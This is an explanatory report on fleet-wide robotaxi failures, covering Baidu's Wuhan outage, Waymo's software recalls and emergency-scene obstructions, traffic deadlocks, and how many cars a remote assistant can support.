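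The cars stopped because they lost their connection, according to Chinese reporting. ifeng's review says that they lost communication with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" that stopped them where they were. Unnamed experts quoted by Internet Info Agency (2026) also suspected the communication links, and staff told passengers by telephone that the network was the problem. Mr Lu's account is consistent with this, since his car could still drive itself to the shoulder two hours later, which requires working brakes, steering and sensors. This is decent evidence that a lost connection stopped the cars, but it does not show what caused the loss. A crashed server, a bad update or a broken telephone link could each have cut them off.

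Baidu suspended the whole Wuhan service on 1 April, and most of the cars stood under covers in remote car parks for months. In August some returned to three outlying districts, away from the busiest roads, though in one of them customers could order a car and wait a long time without getting one. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China's post-outage freeze on new permits, which also affected Baidu's competitors, had ended by July.

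It is hard to estimate how often Wuhan should expect an outage of this size. Baidu began charging for rides there in 2022, so the city has at most about four years of experience with the service, with one known outage on this scale. The 95% interval for one event in four years runs from once every nine months to once in about 160 years. The millions of kilometres the cars drove in that time do not narrow this interval.

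### Defects in every car

A defect in the driving software usually shows up more gradually than a cloud outage, as one car after another meets the situation that triggers it, but sometimes only minutes separate the failures. Waymo's first recall, in February 2024, followed two collisions in Phoenix in which separate Waymos hit the same truck within minutes of each other, according to The Independent's *Driverless Waymo taxis blocked from working in new cities after accidents* (2024). The truck was being towed, and the software could wrongly predict how a towed vehicle would move. KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes* reports that the 2024 recall covered 444 cars. It would have been a strange coincidence for two human drivers to hit the truck, but the second Waymo's collision was close to what one should expect because it ran the same software as the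 first.

A recall of this kind seldom takes cars off the road. US law requires a manufacturer to notify NHTSA of a safety defect even if it has already repaired every car, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*. Waymo estimated in its filings on school buses, floods and roadworks that 100% of the listed vehicles had the defect.

A software update introduced the school-bus defect. Waymo had long designed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025 it released a version that changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. The software then sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. The priority-vehicle design and the prediction software had each presumably worked well enough before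 the update. Waymo describes the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles and lists 12 traffic citations but no collisions.

The first known event was on 22 September, and Waymo finished repairing every car 56 days later. At 2 million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in that time.

The repair may not have been enough. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports that the Austin school district had counted 20 illegal passes by early December, the last of them after Waymo said it had finished the repair. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened a review of the repair in November 2026 because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the repair. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has had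 no citations since March. Some of the incidents may have had other causes. Schools in Atlanta had been reporting cases since May 2025, three months before the release that Waymo blames, and the Austin case of January 2026 followed a remote assistant's wrong answer.

Waymo issued a recall after one of its cars drove into a flood. On 20 April 2026, the empty car was on a road with a 40 mph limit when it detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that the flood, in San Antonio, swept the car away. Every other driverless Waymo could have made the same mistake, so the company listed all 3,791 in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

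Waymo's driverless cars entered freeway construction zones in clusters. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one drove past ramp closure signs into roadworks in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, and five did so on 19 April. On 18 May, seven drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The software had failed to recognise the roadworks, given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both.

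Thirteen entries in 38 days is about one every three days. If the cars had made these mistakes independently, the chance of seven on any single day would be well below 1 in 100,000. Several cars running the same software probably met the same roadworks, or similar ones. The common cause, which the beta-factor model treats as a single event, had two parts here: a defect that had been in the cars for some time and a row of cones that triggered it in several of them at once.

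Waymo stopped driving on freeways, updated its cars between 16 and 29 June and then resumed. The problem had returned by the autumn. According to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, three Waymos entered an active closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, and the next day another tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from every freeway in the state as an "imminent hazard to public safety".

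According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department pointed out that these incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action for the ones in May. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has solved the problem. It does not cover city streets, and Waymo said it would continue freeway tests with people behind the wheel. The company also suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets.

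Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, each for 4,488 vehicles, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. One covers closed freeway lanes and lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. That is eleven in 40 days, compared with thirteen in 38 days before the June update. The two counts don't cover quite the same thing, and nobody outside Waymo can calculate a rate without the number of freeway miles, but the figures don't suggest that the update solved the problem. Waymo was still working on a new remedy when The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* appeared.

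The other recall concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. In May, a Waymo car stopped correctly at an officer's signal. Crossing traffic then blocked its view of the officer, and it rolled forward and hit another car. Waymo finished updating the fleet to address this on 6 November.

### One repair for the whole fleet

But shared software also lets Waymo's engineers correct a mistake in every car without a garage visit. A human driver who learns from a near miss at a school bus improves only their own driving. Waymo's school-bus repair reached 3,067 cars in 12 days. After the flood in San Antonio, Waymo limited where and in what weather its cars could drive, and applied the limits to all 3,791 on the same day.

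Updating a whole fleet quickly only helps if the repair works. In May, the month after it set those limits, Waymo had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. Incidents involving school buses and roadworks also continued after the company said it had updated every car. Because every car receives the same code, an incomplete repair leaves the same fault across the whole fleet.

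Shared software still seems to be an advantage on balance for defects that appear one car at a time and seldom hurt anyone. The recalls over school buses, floods and roadworks involved no reported injuries, and the same software is behind Waymo's low rate of injury crashes. The argument is much weaker for an outage like Wuhan's, where the harm came in the first two hours, before anybody could have written a fix. The cars that needed the fix may also have had no connection to receive it.

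### Containing a fault

Operators can limit the damage by releasing updates in stages. They install a new version on perhaps 1% of the cars, watch for trouble, and then extend it to 10%, and finally to the rest. This works very well if the new version makes cars stop dead within an hour, since only a few dozen cars in a fleet of 3,000 are affected.

Releasing software in stages works badly for catching rare mistakes. Waymo's 12 school-bus citations came in 50 days, or about one per 1.2 million miles at 2 million miles a week. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such event, a trial must cover about three times that distance, or 3.6 million miles. One per cent of the fleet would need about three and a half years to drive that far, and 10% would need 18 weeks. There were surely more violations than citations, but even with five times as many, the 1% stage would take 36 weeks. Waymo's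 dates are consistent with this. The release of 20 August did not reach most of the fleet until mid-September, and the first known event came a few days later. Simulated encounters with school buses might have revealed the defect sooner, if somebody had thought to combine the right circumstances.

Staging also slows repairs. Waymo released the school-bus fix in stages from 5 to 17 November, and the last of the 12 citations came on 14 November. Caution was reasonable because an update had introduced the defect. A restriction that keeps cars away from a place is usually safer to release quickly than new driving code, which may be why Waymo could respond to the flood within a day.

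Some faults can affect the whole fleet even when updates are installed in stages. A security certificate that expires at midnight, for example, expires in every car at once, even if the operator installed it gradually. Changes to maps and servers also need to be made in stages, because staging car software does not protect against a fault in a dispatch system that engineers replace for the whole city at once.

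A second precaution is rollback, or returning to the previous version. It is quick if the old software still works with the current maps and servers. Rollback could in principle have fixed the school-bus defect, which was only in versions from 20 August on, but it would also have removed any improvements in that release. Waymo wrote a correction instead. Rollback would not have helped with the floods and the roadworks because, according to the recall filings, those defects dated back to March 2022, and Waymo had no sound earlier version to restore.

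A more direct remedy is to make the cars less alike. Suppose the operator splits its 1,000 cars into two groups of 500 with different software and separate servers. If β is 10% in each group and the groups share no causes of failure, one group or the other has a mass stop every 5.7 years instead of every 11.4, but each stop involves only 500 cars, and both groups practically never stop together. The average number of stopped cars doesn't change. The split is still worthwhile if 1,000 stopped cars do more than twice the harm of 500, which is likely once every tow truck is in use.

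Running two different systems is expensive because the operator has to develop and test both. Each system also gathers experience half as fast. The two may also have more in common than they seem to. Waymo runs the fifth and sixth generations of its driving system, and the flood recall and the two recalls of November 2026 included both. Engineers who work from the same data and the same assumptions about roads will probably overlook some of the same things. A city that licenses several companies gets more diversity, as long as they do not all use the same cloud provider or mobile network.

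The most useful precaution against lost connections is a car that can manage without one for a while. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith distinguishes a car that keeps moving safely, or reaches a proper minimal risk condition, while it waits for remote help from one that simply pauses. At 40 km/h, a car on an elevated road needs three minutes to reach an exit two kilometres ahead. One Wuhan passenger told HK01 that her car showed warnings for more than ten minutes while driving before it stopped on an elevated road. If her account is right, the car had time to reach a side street.

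This would leave the cars at the kerb instead of in the fast lane during a cloud outage, though it would not make outages rarer. A Chinese national standard, in final draft since June, would require cars to handle a lost connection by themselves. The drive to the kerb should still be short, because the operator cannot tell a disconnected car to stop.

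## When does stopping make things worse?

The disconnected cars in Wuhan stopped, which seems to be what their designers planned. Stopping is usually safest when a single machine can't interpret its situation. But it can leave a car in the path of fast traffic or an ambulance, and when dozens of machines stop in the same few streets, they may all be unable to leave.

### Why designers choose stopping

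The case for stopping rests mostly on physics. A car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so halving the speed removes three quarters of the energy, and a stationary car cannot run anyone over. Even a damaged or disconnected car can usually stop. In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) trace the minimal risk condition to the idea that less motion means less risk.

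Stopping works if the location is safe, few robots stop there at once, and someone can soon move them. All three conditions usually hold on a quiet street with a free kerb.

Stopping on an elevated road is often unsafe. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 17 metres to stop from 30 km/h, but about 69 metres from 80 km/h. At 80 km/h, the same driver would hit a stopped robotaxi at about 58 km/h if a lorry hid it until it was 50 metres away. A lost connection can stop several cars on the same road, and the recovery crew then has to get through the queue behind them. Bad weather can also stop several cars at once. Tandon and colleagues describe a storm in Austin in which several robotaxis pulled over as a precaution, some of them on a ramp, where they partly blocked the traffic and the view of the drivers behind.

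When a robotaxi stops at an emergency scene, traffic may be slow enough that the car is in little danger, but it can block the only lane an ambulance could use. Street closures also divert several robotaxis at once, often into the same side streets. The people close enough to move stopped cars are police officers and paramedics, who have more urgent work.

A crowd can make all three assumptions false at the same time. Pedestrians fill the gaps where a car might have pulled over, road closures hold up many cars at once, and the tow truck has to get through the jam that the stopped cars helped create.

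SAE J3016, the engineering standard that defines the minimal risk condition, does little to rule out a bad stopping place. Smith has argued for four years that it needs a minimum requirement. He also thinks a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in "level 3" of the standard, which requires a person ready to take over. Robotaxi companies describe their cars as level 4, which requires no such person.

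### Eleven incidents

Tandon and colleagues collected eleven public accounts of incidents, dated from 2022 to 2026. The incidents include the North Beach jam of 2023, when about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in a San Francisco neighbourhood with narrow streets, and one in which a delivery robot got in the way of a fire engine in Hollywood.

Tandon and colleagues classify each incident by the part of the driving system that fell short: perception (recognising what is there), planning (deciding what to do) or control (carrying it out). Control appears in seven of the eleven incidents, planning in six and perception in five. These add up to more than eleven because seven incidents have two labels. The counts can't show which part fails most often. Five of the incidents come from one hearing in the California legislature, and a few are not really about stopping, such as the car that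 drove away from police officers. Tandon and colleagues call the collection a small sample and blame inconsistent reporting for the lack of a better one.

The classification also suits single cars better than fleets. It lists the North Beach incident as a control failure, and the suggested remedy is for a failing car to pull over somewhere safe before it stops. That is sensible for one car, but ten cars in the same narrow streets may not find free space at the kerb.

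The paper mostly proposes ways to improve communication between cars and people. A car should recognise a police officer's gestures, understand a spoken order such as "pull over at the curb", and estimate its confidence in both the order and the authority of the person giving it. One experimental system that Tandon and colleagues cite read traffic controllers' gestures correctly almost 97% of the time, in about 0.6 seconds, under controlled conditions and with a limited set of gestures. Nobody yet knows how well it would work in smoke or when the officer is partly hidden. The paper also recommends digital maps of kerbs and roadworks, and better remote assistance or remote driving.

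These ideas are reasonable, and the Austin ambulance case below might have ended sooner with them. They would help less when cars are blocking one another.

### Four cars at a junction

In a *deadlock*, every member of a group waits for another to act first, so none of them ever moves. Computer scientists who studied deadlock in programs that compete for memory or files found that it requires four conditions to hold at once, all of which can occur on a street.

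Imagine a junction of two narrow streets, with one lane in each direction and traffic driving on the right. The traffic lights are out. The junction has four quarters, each big enough for one car, and a car going straight on needs two of them in turn. Four robotaxis arrive together and each enters its first quarter:

| Car | Heading | Quarter it occupies | Quarter it needs next | Car in its way |
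|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | north | south-east | north-east | B |
| B | west | north-east | north-west | C |
| C | south | north-west | south-west | D |
| D | east | south-west | south-east | A |

Only one car fits in a quarter (exclusive use). Each car keeps its quarter while it waits for the next (holding while waiting). Nobody makes a car give up its quarter (no forced release). Car A waits for B, B for C, C for D, and D for A (circular waiting). Better sensors would not help, because each car already detects correctly that it cannot safely go forward.

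Removing any one condition prevents the deadlock. Exclusive use is the hardest to remove because doing so would require a bridge. Holding while waiting disappears if no car enters the junction until it can also leave, the rule drivers know from yellow box markings. Circular waiting disappears if D has to stay behind its line until the south-east quarter is free. C can then cross, followed by B, A and D.

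Once the four cars have met in the middle, the practical remedy is to make one of them back up. Car A reverses a few metres, out of the south-east quarter. D can then drive through, which frees C and then B, and A goes last. Human drivers manage this by waving to each other. But if a fifth robotaxi has stopped a metre behind A, it has to reverse first, and any cars queued behind it have to reverse before it can.

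The order in which cars move matters, and Smith bases his argument about the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, when robotaxis blocked other robotaxis, on this point. He suggests that clearing them may require moving particular cars first, or several together, and that this may be difficult for a company that treats each car as independent. Suppose four remote assistants each receive a request from one of our four cars. Each looks at the pictures, sees a car in the way and advises waiting until it has gone. Each answer is sensible on its own, but the cars stay stuck because every car is waiting for another to move. One person who could see all four cars on a screen would probably have A reverse within a minute.

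Smith is speculating, and Waymo has not published enough about those jams to test his explanation. But the mechanism is plausible, and he has seen robotaxis block one another. A fleet operator is well placed to fix such jams because it knows where all its cars are. Software could list which car is waiting for which and look for a loop, but the list would leave out any human-driven cars in the loop.

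Many jams are simpler than a deadlock. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reports that Sam Gebler, president of San Francisco's firefighters' union, has described robotaxis that travel in a long line and turn into "paperweights" when the first one cannot determine what to do. Moving the first car in such a queue frees the rest, but when more cars are stuck behind a deadlock, a crew may have to start at the back.

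### The Presidio gridlock

On 4 July 2026 San Francisco set off its fireworks from the Golden Gate Bridge, which was closed, and more people than expected came to watch. Many were in the Presidio, a large park at the bridge's southern end with few roads in and out. According to a letter from Mayor Daniel Lurie, which KQED quotes, Waymo's cars were already having trouble with the traffic and pedestrians before the show began. By the end they were stopped in travel lanes, with city shuttle buses stuck among them.

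The number of cars is uncertain. Waymo said "several", Clark said around a dozen, and a witness who filmed the jam said about 20. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports dozens, and KQED reports that more than 30 stuck Waymos blocked the only parking area for the show for hours. Witnesses in different parts of the park saw different cars, so the low counts are probably incomplete, and a total above 30 seems likely.

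SFist's *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (2026) reports that a line of stalled Waymos blocked Edie Road, which leads to a roundabout. Gazetteer SF also mentions videos of Waymos stuck in a roundabout. Once a roundabout's exits fill up, cars can easily end up waiting for each other in a circle, but the published accounts do not show whether this happened or the cars were only queuing.

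Some of the cars' batteries then ran flat, which Waymo told reporters was caused by extreme congestion while the cars were idling, according to NBC Palm Springs (2026). Waymo has not said how many cars were affected. A robotaxi's computers, sensors and air conditioning keep using energy while it stands still. If they draw 3 kilowatts, an assumed figure, a car with 12 kilowatt-hours left (perhaps a seventh of a full charge) would last four hours. The cars that ran flat therefore probably had little charge when they arrived.

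A stopped car can be stuck for much longer if its battery runs out. Before the Waymos' batteries died, a remote assistant might have freed a car with one piece of advice. Afterwards, each car needed a tow truck, which had to get through the same traffic. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that Waymo's staff and the authorities, particularly the fire department, took several hours to reach and clear the cars. One spectator wrote that stalled Waymos had trapped him for more than four hours, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. Many people also lost phone service, according to ABC7 San Francisco, but it is unclear whether the Waymos lost their connections too.

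The stalled Waymos probably made a bad jam much longer. Uber, which competes with Waymo, blamed it for the jam in an email to the city's supervisors, arguing that a few obstructions can affect a whole network when there are few ways in and out. That argument is sound, but Uber's data are less useful as evidence against Waymo. At 9 p.m., 66% of Uber's drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 mph or less, about twice the share on a busy air-show day the previous October. This shows how bad the traffic was, but human drivers could have caused most of it. Rafael Mandelman, the president of the Board of Supervisors, called the stalled Waymos one part of a "stew of bad things", which seems fair.

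Waymo said it would use what it learned to make its service more resilient in major disruptions. It also pointed to events that had gone well, such as the NBA All-Star Weekend and the football World Cup. Those successes are relevant, but a service that copes with most big events can still fail badly at one.

### Ambulances and fire engines

Four days after the fireworks, the federal road safety agency (NHTSA, 2026) wrote to the developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of such cars interfering with police and other emergency workers over the past several months. Some had driven into active emergency scenes, some had blocked ambulances and firefighters, and some had failed to respond to flares, smoke or traffic cones. NHTSA called this a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term for a system that works as designed but whose design is not good enough. It said emergency scenes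 are not rare "edge cases", told developers to put their resources into the problem immediately, and promised meetings by the end of July to hear their solutions.

The letter names no company and gives no incident count. It is good evidence that the regulator considers the problem serious, but it cannot show whether robotaxis obstruct emergency services more often than human drivers do. Individual cases show more clearly what happens.

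Early on 1 March 2026, a Waymo on its way to pick up a passenger in Austin tried to make a U-turn near the scene of a mass shooting and stopped sideways across the street, with an ambulance behind it. A police officer arrived after about 30 seconds and scanned a QR code on the car to reach Waymo's staff. About 30 seconds later he got into the front seat, and he needed nearly another minute to switch off the automated driving and move the car into a parking garage. These times come from a bystander's video, as reported in Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). Waymo said the whole episode lasted less than three minutes.

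The ambulance took another route. The local ambulance service said the car had interfered only briefly and had not significantly affected patient care, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026). The procedure worked, but it depended on a trained officer being there within half a minute and being free to deal with the car during a mass shooting.

Robotaxis caused much longer delays during the December blackout, when they held up one ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, according to the SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority. People had to retrieve at least 63 Waymos by hand, and emergency workers directly handled at least two of them. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse* implies that emergency services removed some 60 cars, but the authority's more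 precise account is probably right. Jalopnik also reports that somebody in San Francisco waited 53 minutes on Waymo's emergency hotline, and that the city's emergency director, Mary Ellen Carroll, told NHTSA that some earlier improvements were "backsliding".

TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis* found at least six emergencies in which police or firefighters had to move a Waymo. In one, a fire near Redwood City closed a freeway, and the highway patrol sent drivers back against the normal direction of traffic. The Waymo could not do this. According to Libero's *I robotaxi Waymo si bloccano, intervengono le forze dell'ordine*, the company had to call 911 and ask officers to drive the car away.

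Six known cases are very few for a company that gives more than 400,000 rides a week, although there are surely others that TechCrunch did not find. The timing matters more than the total, because a robotaxi is most likely to need a police officer's help when something has closed the road, which is often when the officer is busiest.

Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* reports that Carroll told a public hearing that emergency workers were becoming "default roadside assistance" for the cars. Waymo replied that emergency workers had asked for a way to move its cars, that it wanted that option used as little as possible, and that it had helped train 1,000 emergency workers in San Francisco. City supervisor Bilal Mahmood objected that better training still leaves them with the work. His objection is reasonable, though someone at the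 scene will always need a way to move a stopped car.

### Better ways to clear the road

Pulling over is usually better than stopping in the lane, and Waymo says it prefers its cars to move out of the way by themselves when they can. This requires a free kerb and sensors that work well enough to find it. Pulling over can also be the wrong choice. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran over her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her along the road, when staying still would have been far safer. Before pulling over after a collision, a car needs to detect what it has hit and, if it hit a person, locate them.

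Where there is no free kerb, a car can often clear enough space by creeping a few metres. A robotaxi 4.7 metres long standing across a street 7 metres wide leaves a gap of 2.3 metres at best, too narrow for an ambulance 2.5 metres wide. If the robotaxi is 2 metres wide and straightens up along one side, it leaves 5 metres. In Austin the Waymo did inch forward, but it stayed in the way. A car can also creep out of a deadlock, provided there is room behind it. Creeping mainly endangers people close to the car, so in a dense crowd the car may have to wait for somebody to clear a path.

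Manual release works even when the software cannot determine what to do. The Austin officer needed about a minute and a half from scanning the code to driving off. At that pace, one officer would need 45 minutes to move 30 cars, plus the time to walk between them and find somewhere to put them. Manual release may also fail if the phone network is down and the officer cannot reach the company, and it cannot move a car with a flat battery. Officials in four cities told PERF, an American police research organisation, that vehicles and procedures differ between companies, so an officer has to remember which procedure applies to which vehicle. A single procedure for every make of robotaxi would be an inexpensive improvement.

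For fireworks, parades and football matches, it is probably best to keep most robotaxis away. Mandelman has urged state regulators to consider banning Waymos from city streets during major events. A citywide ban seems excessive when the trouble is in one park with few exits. An operator could close that area to its cars, let the last passengers out at the edge, and send away any car with a low battery. Some passengers would then come by Uber or in their own cars, so there would still be a jam, but with fewer vehicles that nobody inside can move.

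An exclusion zone has to start early, while the cars can still drive out. If the operator waits until the roads are full, the zone only keeps more cars from getting stuck. Nobody can close an area before a shooting or a house fire, but the emergency services could send the location to every operator as soon as the first call comes in. In Austin, an early enough alert might have turned the Waymo away before it reached the street.

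## How many machines can one person supervise?

The cars that stopped in the Presidio and in Austin needed people to free them, and operators have far fewer helpers than cars. The number of cars one person can supervise depends on what kind of help the cars need, how often they need it and how long each case takes. In an emergency, all of these can change within minutes.

### Watching, answering and driving

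*Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes remote assistance and remote driving from *remote monitoring*, in which a person only watches the pictures and data a vehicle sends.

A remote driver can drive only one vehicle at a time, so a fleet can manage with fewer drivers than vehicles only when some vehicles are standing still. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) found that six remote drivers could run ten lorries without any loss. With 4.5 drivers for every ten lorries, or just over two lorries per driver, the lorries queued for 10 to 15 minutes on average but still covered more than 95% of the planned distance.

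One person can watch more vehicles than they can drive, but may not notice when one gets into trouble. They can support the most vehicles by answering requests, because they only work when a vehicle needs something. Waymo's assistants answer requests rather than watching the cars continuously, and the car can reject their advice, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026).

The boundary is less clear in practice. At Waymo, only the Event Response Team, which is based in the United States and handles crashes and safety incidents, could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla's staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 mph. The safety engineer Philip Koopman argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers, whatever the companies call them. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*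 (2026), he says the question is whether the car and its assistant are acceptably safe together. That seems right as a test of safety, but staffing also depends heavily on whether a person gives one answer or steers for ten minutes.

### Fan-out

The number of machines one person can supervise without performance dropping is called *fan-out*. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person then needs to get it going again. Each machine therefore takes up a fixed share of the person's time:

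share per machine = IT / (NT + IT)

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

A delivery robot that runs for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help takes up a tenth of a person's time, so one person can run ten. In remote driving, the neglect time (how long a machine can run without help) is close to zero, so the fan-out (the number of machines one person can run) is one.

Olsen and Goodrich point out several ways the formula can mislead. Slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, because it reaches the next obstacle later, but the robot also gets less done. People who do not trust a robot step in before they need to. Someone supervising more robots also has to remember more about each of them, so every interaction takes longer and the real limit is lower than the calculated one.

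The formula also assumes that the machines need help neatly one after another. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a machine spends waiting (WT):

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

A machine may wait because the person is busy with another one or has not noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell call the second cause a loss of *situation awareness*, the person's knowledge of what is going on and what will probably happen next. If our delivery robot waits for a minute each time, fan-out falls from 10 to 9/2 + 1 = 5.5.

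This is a cautious limit, and Cummings and Mitchell do not offer it as an exact prediction. While one machine waits in the queue, the person is usually doing useful work on another, but the time a machine waits because nobody has noticed its problem is wasted.

### Experiments with operators

Cummings and Mitchell tested their idea on 12 people, most with military or flying experience. Each supervised four simulated drones on a bombing mission, in two half-hour sessions with 7 or 13 unexpected changes of plan. An interaction took 81.5 seconds on average. Drones waited 35 seconds when they had to queue and 264 seconds when their trouble had gone unnoticed.

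Including these waits cut the predicted fan-out by between 36% and 67%, depending on how much the software helped, though the percentages are rough because only three people used each version of it. The smallest drop came with the most automated version, which carried out weapon actions unless the person vetoed them within 30 seconds. Another version highlighted busy periods in advance and suggested how to avoid them. In the harder sessions, its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones, which suggests that software meant to reduce workload can distract people from supervising.

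Robotaxis avoid much of this problem by sending a request for help when they are stuck. But if the software mistakes a closed lane for an open one and doesn't recognise the error, the car sends no request, and nobody is watching it.

Colley and colleagues asked 23 people to guide one to four simulated cars through roadworks. The cars' requests for help arrived together, and people had two minutes to deal with all of them. In three versions of the task, people drew the path with a mouse, placed points along it, or chose from paths that the computer suggested. Unless the person zoomed out, guiding a car took at least ten inputs by drawing, seven by placing points and three by choosing. People preferred choosing, and they resolved the fewest requests by drawing. They could handle several cars at once, though less well than one, and four had proved very demanding in pilot tests.

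One person can supervise many more robots by directing them in groups rather than one by one. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied field exercises at American army training sites built to look like towns. A single commander ran a swarm of about 100 ground and air robots and completed the missions, although the estimated workload often crossed the threshold for overload. According to Oregon State University, the commanders chose a "play" for a group of robots and made small adjustments, as a quarterback does in American football. The commanders were trained, and they worked on closed sites where a stopped robot would not block an ambulance, as it could on a city street.

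Sudden changes in workload may matter as well as the amount of work. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of drone swarms in which one drone disappeared, and asked what colour it was. When the swarm grew or shrank by two or four drones between clips, accuracy hardly changed. When it grew by eight, people did worse than if the swarm had been that size all along. Several described feeling stressed or panicked. Hunt and colleagues concede that software could do most of this monitoring, so the result is only weak evidence about people who answer requests. They also consider a universal fan-out impractical, because the limit varies so much with the task.

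### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

On 17 February 2026, Waymo had 3,000 cars and about 70 remote assistants on duty at any one time, or about 43 cars per assistant. About half of the assistants work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

The true load could be lower, because many of the 3,000 cars are parked or charging at any given moment. It could also be higher, because the 70 staff include the Event Response Team, whose tasks take longer. After the Santa Monica collision with a child, for example, an assistant in Michigan called 911 and then directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB, the federal accident investigator. The fleet has also grown since February. If the number of staff had stayed the same, 4,000 cars would be about 57 per person.

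One person could plausibly supervise 43 cars if the cars need little help, although in the earlier experiments that Cummings and Mitchell cite, people controlled at most 12 aircraft or 8 ground vehicles. Several studies have found that people perform significantly worse once they are busy more than 70% of the time. That limit allows 42 minutes of work an hour, or about 59 seconds for each car. If we assume that a request takes 20 seconds to handle, each car could send about three an hour.

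Nobody outside Waymo knows how many requests for help its cars send. In *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, Goodall (2024) assumed that each car sends one request every 397 hours and that each request takes five minutes to handle. At that rate, 3,000 cars driving round the clock would keep less than one person busy. Goodall based the interval on how often Waymo's test cars switched out of automated driving in 2018, which is a poor guide to how often a driverless car requests help. Waymo pays for 70 people, which suggests that requests are much more frequent or that the company keeps a large reserve.

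A shared team of 70 is also far more efficient than 70 people with 43 cars each. Call centres work out their staffing with the *Erlang C formula*, which Goodall applies to remote operators. If N people are on duty and the requests would keep A of them busy on average, the chance that a new request has to wait is:

chance of waiting = T / (S + T)

T = (A^N / N!) × N / (N − A)

S = the sum of A^i / i! for every i from 0 to N − 1

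One person who is busy 70% of the time makes 70% of requests wait. For a team of 70, with 20 seconds per request, the formula gives:

| Requests per second | Staff busy | Requests that wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.45 | 70% | 0.3% | practically none |
| 3.15 | 90% | 29% | 0.8 seconds |
| 3.33 | 95% | 57% | 3.3 seconds |

Even at 95%, a passenger would hardly notice the delay. This is good on an ordinary evening, but it also means a large team shows little sign of strain until almost everyone is busy. Above 3.5 requests a second, the formula no longer applies because requests arrive faster than 70 people can answer them.

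### When all the cars need help at once

Erlang's formula assumes that requests arrive independently. They don't when traffic lights go out, because the outage affects every car in the area at the same time.

Suppose 1,000 cars are driving through a blackout, each sends a request after two minutes of driving on average, and each request takes 20 seconds to answer. At first the cars send 1,000 ÷ 120 = 8.3 requests a second, but 70 people can answer only 3.5. The queue grows, and waiting cars send no new requests, so the flow slows until it matches what the staff can handle. From then on:

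cars being helped = 70

cars driving = 3.5 × 120 = 420

cars waiting = 1,000 − 70 − 420 = 510

Each request then waits 510 ÷ 3.5 = 146 seconds, and more than half the fleet is stopped at any moment. The queue approaches 510 cars quickly, with about 460 waiting after five minutes.

Fan-out gives the same answer. With a neglect time of 120 seconds and an interaction time of 20 seconds, fan-out is 120/20 + 1 = 7 cars per person, so 70 people can support 490 cars. The other 510 are in the queue. In this example, adding another car lengthens the queue but doesn't increase the number driving.

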